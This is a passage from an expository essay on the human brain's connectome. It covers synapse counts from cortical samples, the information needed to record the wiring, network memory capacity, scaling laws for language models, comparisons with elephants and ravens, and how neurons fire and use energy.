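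Counting per neuron gives a better match. The sample has about 9,500 synapses per neuron, which works out to about 150 trillion for the 16 billion neurons in the cortex. One sample from a patient with epilepsy cannot settle the question, but both calculations suggest that the cortex has around 100 trillion synapses, give or take a factor of two.

The ratio also gives reason to doubt the highest totals, near 1,000 trillion synapses, which seem to come from applying a figure for cortical neurons to the whole brain. If all 86 billion neurons had 9,500 synapses each, the brain would have about 820 trillion, but four-fifths of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells receive far fewer inputs.

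Zanichelli and colleagues give two different figures for the sample's share of the brain, 0.00007% in their text and 0.000001% in a table. The figure in the text is close, since a brain has a volume of about 1.2 million mm³ and the sample, at one cubic millimetre, is about 0.00008% of that. The figure in the table is about 80 times too small. The error may have come from confusing a fraction with a percentage, since Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped in Spectacular Detail* describes the sample as one-millionth of a brain, which is 0.000001 as a fraction but 0.0001 as a percentage.

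### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has come close to both in a mouse. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos. They then sliced the same tissue and imaged it with five electron microscopes, which took about six months.

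| | Human temporal cortex | Mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | about 0.93 mm³ |
| Neurons | 16,087 | about 120,000 |
| Synapses detected | 150 million | 524 million |
| Synapses after correcting for errors | 153 million | about 565 million |
| Synapses per neuron | about 9,500 | about 4,700 |
| Images | 1.4 petabytes | 2 petabytes |

The mouse tissue has about four times as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the human tissue, but the human tissue has about twice as many per neuron. Some of the difference may reflect the part of the cortex rather than the species, because only one of the samples comes from a visual area.

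Neither map is a complete wiring diagram, even of its own cubic millimetre. The software breaks some axons into fragments and joins others that do not belong together, and people must correct these mistakes by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully corrected neurons in the human sample. In the mouse, Bae and colleagues had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons to varying degrees after more than a million edits. Many axons also leave the block, so the synapses they make outside it are missing from the maps.

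The corrected mouse axons nonetheless show how much neurons differ. The longest excitatory axon measured 18.9 mm and made 2,483 output synapses inside the block. Inhibitory axons made an average of 2,754, but individual axons ranged from 99 to 14,019.

### Most possible links are absent

A brain with 86 billion neurons has about 7.4 × 10²¹ ordered pairs of neurons, counting A to B and B to A separately. If each of 100 trillion synapses joined a different pair, one in 74 million possible links would exist. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the share would be one in 7.4 million. For the cortex alone, *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* puts the chance of a link at about one in a million, assuming 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each.

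Smaller brains are less sparse. In the fruit fly, about one pair of neurons in 10,000 has a synapse. Larger brains are sparser because each neuron has roughly the same number of synapses but more possible partners. If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of synapses, the number of links doubles but the number of possible links quadruples. Neurons cannot just add more synapses, partly because space is limited. In the human sample, axons and dendrites fill almost three-quarters of the tissue and cell bodies fill less than a tenth, not counting the fluid between cells and the fatty sheaths around some axons.

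The number of linked pairs of cells is somewhat smaller than the number of synapses, because an axon can make several synapses on the same cell. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that 96.5% of the links in their sample had one synapse and 3% had two. The true share of links with several synapses is probably higher, because the software had split many axons into pieces. On one axon that the researchers corrected by hand, only 72% of the links had a single synapse, and one link had 53.

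The researchers tested whether chance could explain such strong links. They kept the real paths of the axons and dendrites but let each simulated axon place its synapses at random on any dendrite within reach. Strong links were much rarer in the simulation than in the tissue. At least some neurons therefore seem to form more synapses with particular partners than chance would produce, and a replica that matched only the average density of synapses would lose that pattern.

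### Local wiring, long tracts and loops

The average chance that two neurons are connected is also misleading because the chance for any given pair depends strongly on distance. Two neurons a tenth of a millimetre apart are far more likely to share a synapse than two on opposite sides of the brain. Long axons take up space and use energy, and wiring is relatively more local in larger brains.

In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) estimated how many axons run between areas of the cortex. They used a form of MRI that tracks water moving along bundles of axons. These scans show a pathway's relative strength but cannot count its axons, so the researchers calibrated them against the corpus callosum, the thick bundle between the two hemispheres, where others had counted axons under a microscope. The median was about 6,200 axons between two areas in the same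 hemisphere and 1,300 between areas in opposite hemispheres.

These numbers are very small for areas of this size. A widely used map divides the cortex into 360 areas, which works out to about 44 million of the cortex's 16 billion neurons per area. Even if all 6,200 axons ran in the same direction, there would be only one for every 7,000 neurons. The estimate assumes that scan signal and axon count are related in the same way everywhere as in the corpus callosum, which may not be true. But the calibration would have to be wrong by a very large factor for most pairs of areas to be densely connected.

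Rosen and Halgren suggest that detailed information travels between distant areas either in steps, through chains of dense local connections, or along a few unusually rich long-range pathways. If it travels in steps, a replica would need accurate local wiring even to reproduce long-distance communication.

Many of these routes also form loops. In a small loop, an excitatory neuron activates an inhibitory neighbour, which then reduces the first neuron's activity. In a larger one, the visual cortex receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and sends signals back to it. Visual areas of the cortex also send signals to one another. A neuron's output can therefore return to affect the same neuron a few milliseconds later, so we cannot predict the network's behaviour by following signals once from input to output.

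### The information in the wiring

A simple way to write down the brain's wiring is to number the neurons and, under each one, list the numbers of the neurons it sends signals to. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes

log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36.3 bits.

For 100 trillion synapses, this comes to 3.63 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes (a terabyte is 10¹² bytes). The dispute over the number of neurons hardly affects the total, since each synapse would take 35.8 bits with 61 billion neurons and 36.5 bits with 99 billion.

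The list must also include the strength of each synapse. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) estimated how finely strengths vary by comparing pairs of synapses between the same axon and the same dendrite in the rat hippocampus. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets it. The differences were small enough, compared with the overall range of sizes, to distinguish about 26 levels. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, each strength would take 4.7 bits, and 100 trillion of them would take about 59 terabytes. The wiring and strengths together would take about 510 terabytes.

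The figure of 4.7 bits may not apply to the whole brain. Bromer and colleagues (2018) found only 2.7 bits per synapse in another part of the rat hippocampus, rising to 3.7 after they stimulated the pathway to strengthen it. Samavat and colleagues (2024) reanalysed synapses from the first region with a different method and obtained 4.1 to 4.6 bits. All these studies use a synapse's size as a stand-in for its strength, and the brain may not use all 26 distinguishable sizes. But the number of bits per synapse has little effect on the total. At 2.7 bits, the strengths would take 34 terabytes instead of 59, and the list of targets would still take 450 terabytes.

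A more efficient code could shorten that list. The order of a neuron's targets does not matter, and for 1,200 different targets, a code that ignores order needs about 28 bits per target instead of 36. Local connections could take fewer bits still, because identifying one neuron among the nearest million takes only 20. Recording which of 10,000 positions on the receiving cell each synapse occupies would add another 13 bits per synapse, or about 170 terabytes in total. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, all these totals become about ten times larger, and the basic list would take about 5 petabytes. A running model would also need memory for whatever changes from moment to moment.

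Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images needed to find a human brain's wiring would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, where a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. We can get a figure in this range by dividing the brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide. One cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of these cubes, so the brain's 1.2 million cubic millimetres contain 1.2 × 10²¹. At 2 bytes per cube, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, nearly five million times as much as the 510-terabyte list.

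The gap is so large because the microscope records everything in the tissue at the same resolution. The human sample takes up about 9 megabytes of images per synapse, whereas a synapse's target and strength fit into about 5 bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite compression methods that shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Builders would need the images until they had traced and checked the wiring, and might want to keep them longer in case a feature they had left out of the list turned out to matter.

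## Why the number of connections matters, and what it leaves unexplained

In model networks, adding connections lets the network store more, shortens the routes between its cells and changes how their activity varies together. In artificial networks, it usually also reduces errors. These findings suggest that a replica would need about as many synapses as the brain, which has 100 trillion or more. But comparisons between species show that animals with larger brains or more neurons are not always more capable.

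### How much a network can store

John Hopfield published a simple model of memory in 1982. Each of its N neurons is either active (+1) or silent (−1) and receives input from all the others. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are in the same state and weakens it between any two that differ. This is a version of a rule the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, often summed up as "cells that fire together wire together". If we set the neurons to a damaged copy of the pattern, each one adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strength, and takes the sign of the total. After a few rounds, the network usually settles into the original pattern.

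All the patterns share the same connections, so they interfere with one another. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) reports that a large network of N neurons can recall about 0.138N random patterns with fewer than 1.5% of the neurons in the wrong state. A network of 1,000 neurons has about a million connections, counting each direction separately, and can recall about 138 patterns. Each pattern contains 1,000 bits, so the network stores about 0.14 bits per connection.

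Hebb's rule stores fewer patterns than the connections allow. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out how many patterns a network could store with the best possible weights, whatever rule set them. Each pattern rules out some settings of a neuron's incoming weights. As *Neural networks* (2023) explains, she calculated the volume of the settings that remain, which shrinks to zero when the network reaches its capacity. The capacity for random patterns is 2N.

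We can also get 2N by counting. Suppose a neuron with N inputs has to fire for some of P patterns and stay silent for the rest. There are 2ᴾ ways to divide the patterns, and in 1965 Thomas Cover showed that a neuron with a threshold of zero can typically produce

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 inputs and 4 patterns, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 divisions. The share is always exactly half when P = 2N, and for large N it falls steeply around that point. A neuron with 100 inputs can produce over 99.9% of the divisions of 150 patterns but under 0.1% of the divisions of 250.

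At Gardner's limit, the network of 1,000 neurons would store 2,000 patterns, or 2 bits per connection, about 14 times as much as with Hebb's rule. In *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2026) came close to this limit with networks of 100 neurons. They trained each neuron so that its input from the other neurons carried the same information about its output as the target pattern did. This raised the capacity to 1.59N, and a refined version reached 1.70N.

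Above about 0.8N, the stored patterns were stable, but almost any error in the cue prevented recall. A memory is of little use to an animal that must supply all of it to retrieve it. Blümel and colleagues found the same problem with the other learning rules they tested. They also describe their rule as biologically implausible on its own, because each neuron needs detailed statistics about its inputs.

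Some newer models, called dense associative memories, can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of input neurons. They do this by adding a second layer of neurons. The size of that layer limits how many patterns they can store, so these models also need more connections to store more.

Capacity also depends on whether the network must recall a pattern or only recognise it, as when we know a face but not where we saw it. Recalling a pattern takes about N bits, while recognising it takes only about one bit. Tyulmankov explains that a network with N² connections can therefore recall a number of patterns proportional to N but recognise a number proportional to N².

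Language models also store more as they grow. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models, including many on random strings. Random strings contain no regularities, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model.

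Other studies give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a trained model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for invented facts. The figure evidently depends on the task and the training, but in models of the same design the total memorized grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

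When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32, its capacity rose only from 3.51 bits to 3.83. A synapse may likewise hold much less usable memory than the 4.7 bits that its 26 distinguishable sizes are estimated to encode.

A network also doesn't become more capable just by memorising more. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of that text. In their own experiments, models started to learn general patterns once the training data exceeded what the models could memorise.

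### How far a signal can spread

A commonly quoted average for the human brain is 7,000 synapses per neuron. If each one led to a different cell chosen at random, a signal could reach 7,000 cells in one step and about 49 million in two. After three steps there would be 343 billion routes, four times as many as the brain has neurons. Some routes would end at the same cell, so the share of neurons reached would be about

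1 − e^(−343/86) ≈ 98%.

With only 1,200 synapses per neuron, three steps would reach about 2% of the brain, but a fourth would reach nearly all of it.

Real wiring is more clustered, so many routes lead back to the same cells. *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping* (van Albada, Helias and Diesmann, 2014) describes a local circuit in the cortex as roughly 100,000 neurons with about 10,000 synapses each, where any two neurons have about a 10% chance of being connected. If no axon left this circuit, two steps would reach every cell in it, so a third would reach no new ones.

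A few long connections can greatly shorten the routes through a network. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz studied a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its 10 nearest neighbours. The average shortest route between two nodes was about 50 steps. When they redirected 1% of the links to random nodes, the average fell to a fraction of that, yet each node's neighbours stayed almost as tightly linked to one another as before. They found a similar arrangement in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The average shortest route between its neurons was 2.65 steps, compared with 2.25 in a random network of the same size, but a neuron's neighbours were over five times as likely to be linked to one another.

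The human brain also has clusters and long-distance axons, so most of its neurons are probably only a few steps apart. But a signal can reach a neuron without making it fire. In one of van Albada and colleagues' model networks, an excitatory spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.1 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 15 millivolts above rest. A neuron at rest would therefore need about 150 spikes arriving almost together to fire. A single spike does not set off the whole brain in three steps, but a neuron can combine signals that started in many different places.

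### Why a small network is not a miniature brain

The brain has thousands of synapses for each neuron, so synapses take up most of the memory in a simulation. Researchers often save memory by modelling fewer of them. van Albada and colleagues asked whether a network with fewer synapses could keep both the average activity of its neurons and the correlations between them. Two neurons are correlated if their firing tends to rise and fall at related times.

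They begin with a single group of on-off neurons. Let K be the number of inputs per neuron, J the strength of each input, and S how strongly a neuron responds to a small change in its total input. The group's influence on itself is then

W = S × J × K.

If each neuron takes a time τ to respond, the correlations include a component that fades over τ/(1 − W). Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds and W is −4, which means the neurons strongly inhibit one another. This component then fades over 2 milliseconds. If we remove half the inputs and change nothing else in the formula, W becomes −2 and the component fades over 3.3 milliseconds.

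Doubling the strength of the remaining inputs would restore W and the average input. But it would also make the input from inside the network noisier. The variance of that input is proportional to J²K, so doubling J and halving K doubles the variance. To compensate, we can reduce the random input from outside the network, but only until none is left. The smallest share of synapses that we can keep is therefore

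internal variance / (internal variance + external variance).

If 90% of the variance comes from inside the network, we can remove only 10% of the synapses. Van Albada and colleagues found a limit of about 10% in a detailed model of a cortical circuit, but they could remove 27% in a simpler network.

Another common method makes J proportional to 1/√K, which keeps the internal variance constant but changes W. When the researchers used it to enlarge a network from 10,000 neurons to 50,000, the activity developed large oscillations. Changing the number of neurons also affects the size of the correlations. If we halve both the number of neurons and the number of inputs to each one, and double the strength of each input, the correlations become about twice as large. Researchers can correct for that in their analysis, but the neurons in the smaller model still receive more strongly correlated input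 than those in the full-sized network.

The result has exceptions, such as networks with certain symmetries. It concerns simplified neurons in a steady state, and it does not show that a smaller network would perform any particular task less well. Van Albada and colleagues say it does not imply a minimum size for all network models. They conclude that researchers should check each reduced model against one close to the natural size.

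Markus Diesmann, one of the three, has since gone further. He told New Scientist that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*. In the same article, the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny cautioned that a brain-sized simulation is still not a simulation of the brain.

### Size and error in trained networks

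Engineers can vary the size of an artificial network and measure how well it performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and training, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N cut the loss by about 5%, and multiplying N by ten cut the loss by about 16%. Within wide limits, it hardly mattered whether the extra parameters made the network deeper or wider.

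Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted the loss with

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Their new model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same amount of computation. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the published constants did not fit the data well, but their own fit supported a similar balance between parameters and text.

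Developers now treat size as one of several things they can increase. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention trained on nearly 1,900. Training a small model for longer can be worthwhile because a small model costs less to run. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have also improved models by rewarding correct answers in training and by letting the models compute for longer before they answer, neither of which requires more parameters.

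Scaling laws give some reason to expect that a network with more connections can do more if its design, its learning rule and the quality of its data stay the same. Brains of different species differ in all of these, so the laws cannot predict how capable an animal is from its number of synapses.

### What connections cost

Even if more connections help, a skull has no room for every neuron to connect to every other. The cubic millimetre of human cortex described earlier has about 146 million synapses, so each synapse takes up about 7 cubic micrometres of tissue, including its share of the axons and dendrites. At that size, all 7.4 × 10²¹ possible links would fill about 50,000 cubic metres, or a cube 37 metres wide. The axons would have to be much longer to cross that cube, which would make it larger still.

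Even sparse wiring takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger. In *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex* (2000), Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species and found that the volume of white matter, which is mostly long axons, grows as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23. A cortex with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

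They explain the exponent geometrically. If each square millimetre of cortex sends out long axons with the same total cross-section, the volume of white matter is proportional to the area of the cortex times the average length of the axons. That length grows with the width of the brain, which is roughly proportional to the cube root of its volume. If the cortex had the same thickness in every species, its area would be proportional to its volume, and the exponent would be 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. But the cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, which lowers the exponent by about 0.10.

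*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,432 grams of grey matter and 1,382 grams of white matter in the cortex of one African elephant. The elephant had only about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex, compared with 80,000 in humans. Zhang and Sejnowski's assumption could still hold if elephants have fewer but thicker long axons.

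A machine would face somewhat different limits. Electronic signals travel so much faster than spikes that one wire can carry messages from many simulated neurons in turn. But connections would still constrain it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processor speed does.

### Elephants, ravens and a missing cerebellum

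The total number of neurons does not seem to determine intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, three times the human average, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that elephants do less well than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror.

An elephant has 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cortex, about a third of the human number. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons may process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* also points to the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle. African elephants pinch objects between two "fingers" at the tip of the trunk, while Asian elephants tend to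 wrap the trunk around them, and the African species has a relatively larger cerebellum by about 15%.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex explains human abilities better than the number in the whole brain. They had previously proposed the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, which would put the elephant far ahead of us. The revised hypothesis fits the elephant, but it is hard to reconcile with a 2014 estimate by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number.

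These comparisons are also of neurons, not connections. The elephant has nearly three times as much cortical grey matter as a human. If its synapses were as dense as in the human sample, its cortex would have about 200 trillion, compared with 73 trillion for ours by the same calculation. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues did not count synapses, and the density may well be lower. But they estimate that neurons in the elephant's cortex, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than in other mammals, which leaves room for many more synapses per cell. The elephant's low number of cortical neurons therefore does not show that its cortex has few connections.

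The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people have grown up without one. In 2014 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China whose brain scans showed no cerebellum. She began to speak intelligibly at six and walk unaided at seven, and she still had slurred speech and an unsteady walk. Her intellectual impairment was mild. If the rest of her brain was typical, she had only about 17 billion neurons.

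Her case shows that a person can think and speak with a fifth of the usual number of neurons. She was probably missing a much smaller share of her synapses, since most cerebellar neurons receive only about four inputs each. Her case does not show that the cerebellum is unimportant, because she had difficulties and the rest of her brain had developed without it.

Ravens have fewer neurons still. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has about 2.2 billion neurons, packed more densely than in most mammals. Small, closely packed neurons need less wiring to reach one another. About 1.2 billion of the raven's neurons are in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex. In an experiment published in 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave five ravens the chance to choose a tool they would need later.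 The birds usually chose correctly, even when they had to wait 17 hours to use it. Critics think the birds may have just learned to value objects that had earned them food. Even if so, a brain with about one-fortieth as many neurons as ours supports flexible behaviour.

### Synapses and parameters

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models have at most about a trillion. Yet GPT-4, he said, knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that such models may have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

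The ratio of a hundred to one still holds for at least one recent model. In *Mistral Large 4* (October 2026), Mistral AI reports that its model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The brain would have about 95 synapses for each parameter, or about 2,000 for each active one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so we can't calculate the ratio for those. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* proposes estimating a model's size from how many facts it can recall.

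However, an artificial network can use the same parameter in many places, while a synapse connects only one pair of cells. Suppose a network has to detect an edge at any of 1,000 positions in an image, using 25 inputs at each position. An artificial network can apply the same 25 parameters at every position, but a brain would need 25,000 synapses. In this respect, comparing the number of synapses with the number of parameters exaggerates the brain's advantage.

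In other respects, comparing the number of synapses with the number of weights understates the brain's capacity. A typical artificial layer connects every unit to every unit in the next layer, so the network can learn only by changing the weights. A brain can also form and remove synapses, and specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes about 36 bits, compared with fewer than 5 for its strength. A synapse's strength also changes over milliseconds to minutes as signals pass through it, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use.

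Hinton's inference also depends on what we count as knowledge. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Mistral's model could store about 470 gigabytes. At 1 bit per synapse, 100 trillion synapses could store 12.5 terabytes, about 26 times as much. No person can recite nearly that much text. The brain may store information inefficiently, but it also uses its synapses to see, move and regulate the body, which a test of factual knowledge doesn't measure.

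The learning algorithms certainly differ. Language models learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. For a weight in an early layer, this calculation uses the weights and errors of the later layers, whereas Hebb's rule uses only the activity of the two cells that a synapse connects. Tyulmankov describes approximations to backpropagation that real synapses might be able to carry out, but says they do not scale well to more complex data and networks.

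Backpropagation may therefore be better at packing facts into a limited number of connections. But it usually has far more data. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person with 100 trillion synapses has about 40,000 synapses for every second of experience. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text has the opposite problem, with nearly 1,900 tokens for each parameter. A learning rule that suits one of these situations may do badly in the other.

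## How neurons process electrical signals

A neuron might only add up its inputs and fire when the total is high enough, like the unit McCulloch and Pitts described, or it might combine them in more complicated ways. We can't determine which from a count of neurons and synapses, but the answer affects how simple the parts of a replica could be.

### From synapse to spike

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. The cell maintains this difference with molecular pumps that push sodium ions out and bring potassium ions in. When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse, the chemical released there opens channels in the receiving cell, and sodium flows in. This raises the cell's voltage, often by only a fraction of a millivolt. The change spreads along the dendrite towards the cell body and weakens on the way because charge leaks out through the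 membrane. Inhibitory synapses counteract the rise.

If the voltage at the start of the axon rises by about 15 mV, sodium channels there begin to open. The sodium that enters raises the voltage further, which opens more channels, and within a millisecond the voltage jumps by about 100 mV. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage back down. Each stretch of axon triggers the next in the same way, so the voltage spike reaches the far end at full height.

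The leaky integrate-and-fire model keeps only the summing, the leak and the threshold:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here V is the voltage, V_rest is its resting value, I is the input current and R is the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds and leaks away. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it up. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Unlike the Hodgkin-Huxley model, this model does not describe how the spike arises.

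Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds (ms), the threshold is 15 mV above rest and a steady input supplies a drive RI of 20 mV. Starting from rest, the voltage rises as

V − V_rest = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) mV, with t in milliseconds.

The voltage reaches the 15 mV threshold when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, which is after 20 × ln 4, or about 28 ms. If it resets to rest at once, the neuron fires about 36 times a second. A drive of 40 mV makes it fire about 106 times a second. With a drive of 14 mV it never fires, because the voltage levels off below the threshold. The model converts the strength of an input into a frequency of spikes, as Adrian's nerve fibres did.

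Synaptic input can easily produce a drive of 20 mV. If each input spike raises the voltage by 0.1 mV, then 10,000 synapses that each deliver one spike a second supply 10,000/s × 0.1 mV × 0.02 s = 20 mV on average. The neuron would fire 36 times a second in response to cells that fire once a second. In a network of such neurons, activity would grow out of control, which is one reason the cortex needs inhibition to cancel much of the excitation.

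Whether this neuron fires also depends on when its inputs arrive. Three inputs of 5 mV that arrive together bring it to its threshold. If they arrive 10 ms apart, the first two have partly leaked away by the time the third arrives, and the voltage peaks at only 9.9 mV.

### A hundred steps in half a second

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, while a 3-gigahertz processor completes 3 million cycles per millisecond. Yet people can recognise a face or a word in about half a second. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that this leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row, at 5 milliseconds each. Artificial intelligence programs of the time took millions of steps for comparable tasks. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do much of its work in parallel.

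The brain has even less time for some tasks. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 ms each and asked whether they contained an animal. After about 150 ms, electrical signals from the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals. That is enough time for about 30 steps of 5 ms each.

The argument limits only the number of steps that can follow one another. The total amount of work can still be large, since 86 billion neurons all taking part in each of a hundred steps would complete 8.6 trillion updates. The argument does not apply to tasks that can take minutes, such as long division or planning a journey. A fast enough processor could also update the simulated neurons one after another, so the argument does not show that only a parallel machine could replicate a brain. Graphics chips already carry out thousands of operations at once, so the contrast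 with the brain is sharpest for a single conventional processor core.

### How energy limits firing

Most neurons are silent at any given moment, and the best evidence comes from the brain's energy supply. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for the brains of young adults. Burning that much glucose releases about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts, though other estimates are as low as 17 watts. The brain uses about a fifth of the whole body's energy at rest.

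In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin worked out how a rat's cortex uses energy. They estimated how many ions cross the membrane during a spike and the synaptic responses it causes, then how much ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, the pumps need to move those ions back. Lennie adapted their figures to human neurons, which have longer axons and more synapses. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, over three times as many as in a rat. The responses at the receiving synapses account for 52% of that use, and sending the spike along the axon accounts for 33%.

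He then compared this cost with the supply. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute, of which about half, 1.7 × 10²¹, power the ion pumps. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹. That leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause, at 2.2 billion molecules per spike. Shared among 19 billion neurons, this pays for

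3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second,

or one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 ms, only about one cortical neuron in 312 can send one at any given time, and only if all the others are silent.

The exact figure is sensitive to Lennie's assumptions because it depends on the small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10% less energy, a third more would be left for spikes. He also assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, nearly twice the 9,500 in the cubic millimetre of human cortex described earlier. The lower number would raise his estimate to about 0.22 spikes per second. But even when he chose values that made spikes use little energy, the average was only 0.94 spikes per second. Researchers who record from single neurons often find higher rates, which Lennie attributes partly to active cells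 being easier to find.

Demanding mental tasks barely change the brain's total energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which compared glucose use and blood flow during demanding tasks and at rest. The brain used just 5% more energy during the tasks. By contrast, a conventional processor's power use can rise severalfold when it goes from idling to full load. Energy use can change more within individual brain regions. Lennie notes that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern, an increase that would supply enough energy for one neuron in 63 to fire 50 times a second.

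### Graded voltages and local memory

Neurons use both graded voltages in their dendrites and all-or-none spikes. Graded signals suit short distances, where currents from many synapses add together, but they would fade along a long axon. Most neurons in the retina send signals only short distances, so they can work without spikes.

Nearly every signal in a conventional processor is one of two voltages. Each logic gate restores its output to one of these voltages, so small errors do not build up, even though adding two numbers takes many gates. A clock sets when the results are read. A neuron's spike also has a standard height, but no clock sets its timing, which can vary continuously. The brain is therefore neither purely digital nor purely analogue.

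The two also store information differently. A synapse's strength determines how much an arriving spike changes the receiving cell's voltage, so the synapse both stores a value and applies it. A conventional computer keeps most of its data in a separate memory and must fetch each value before using it. According to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 65,000 times as much. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites this difference in design as a reason a standard computer might need more resources than a count of arithmetic operations suggests. The ratio of 65,000 is close to a worst case, though, because processors keep recently used numbers in small memories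 nearby, and a program can fetch a value once and use it many times.

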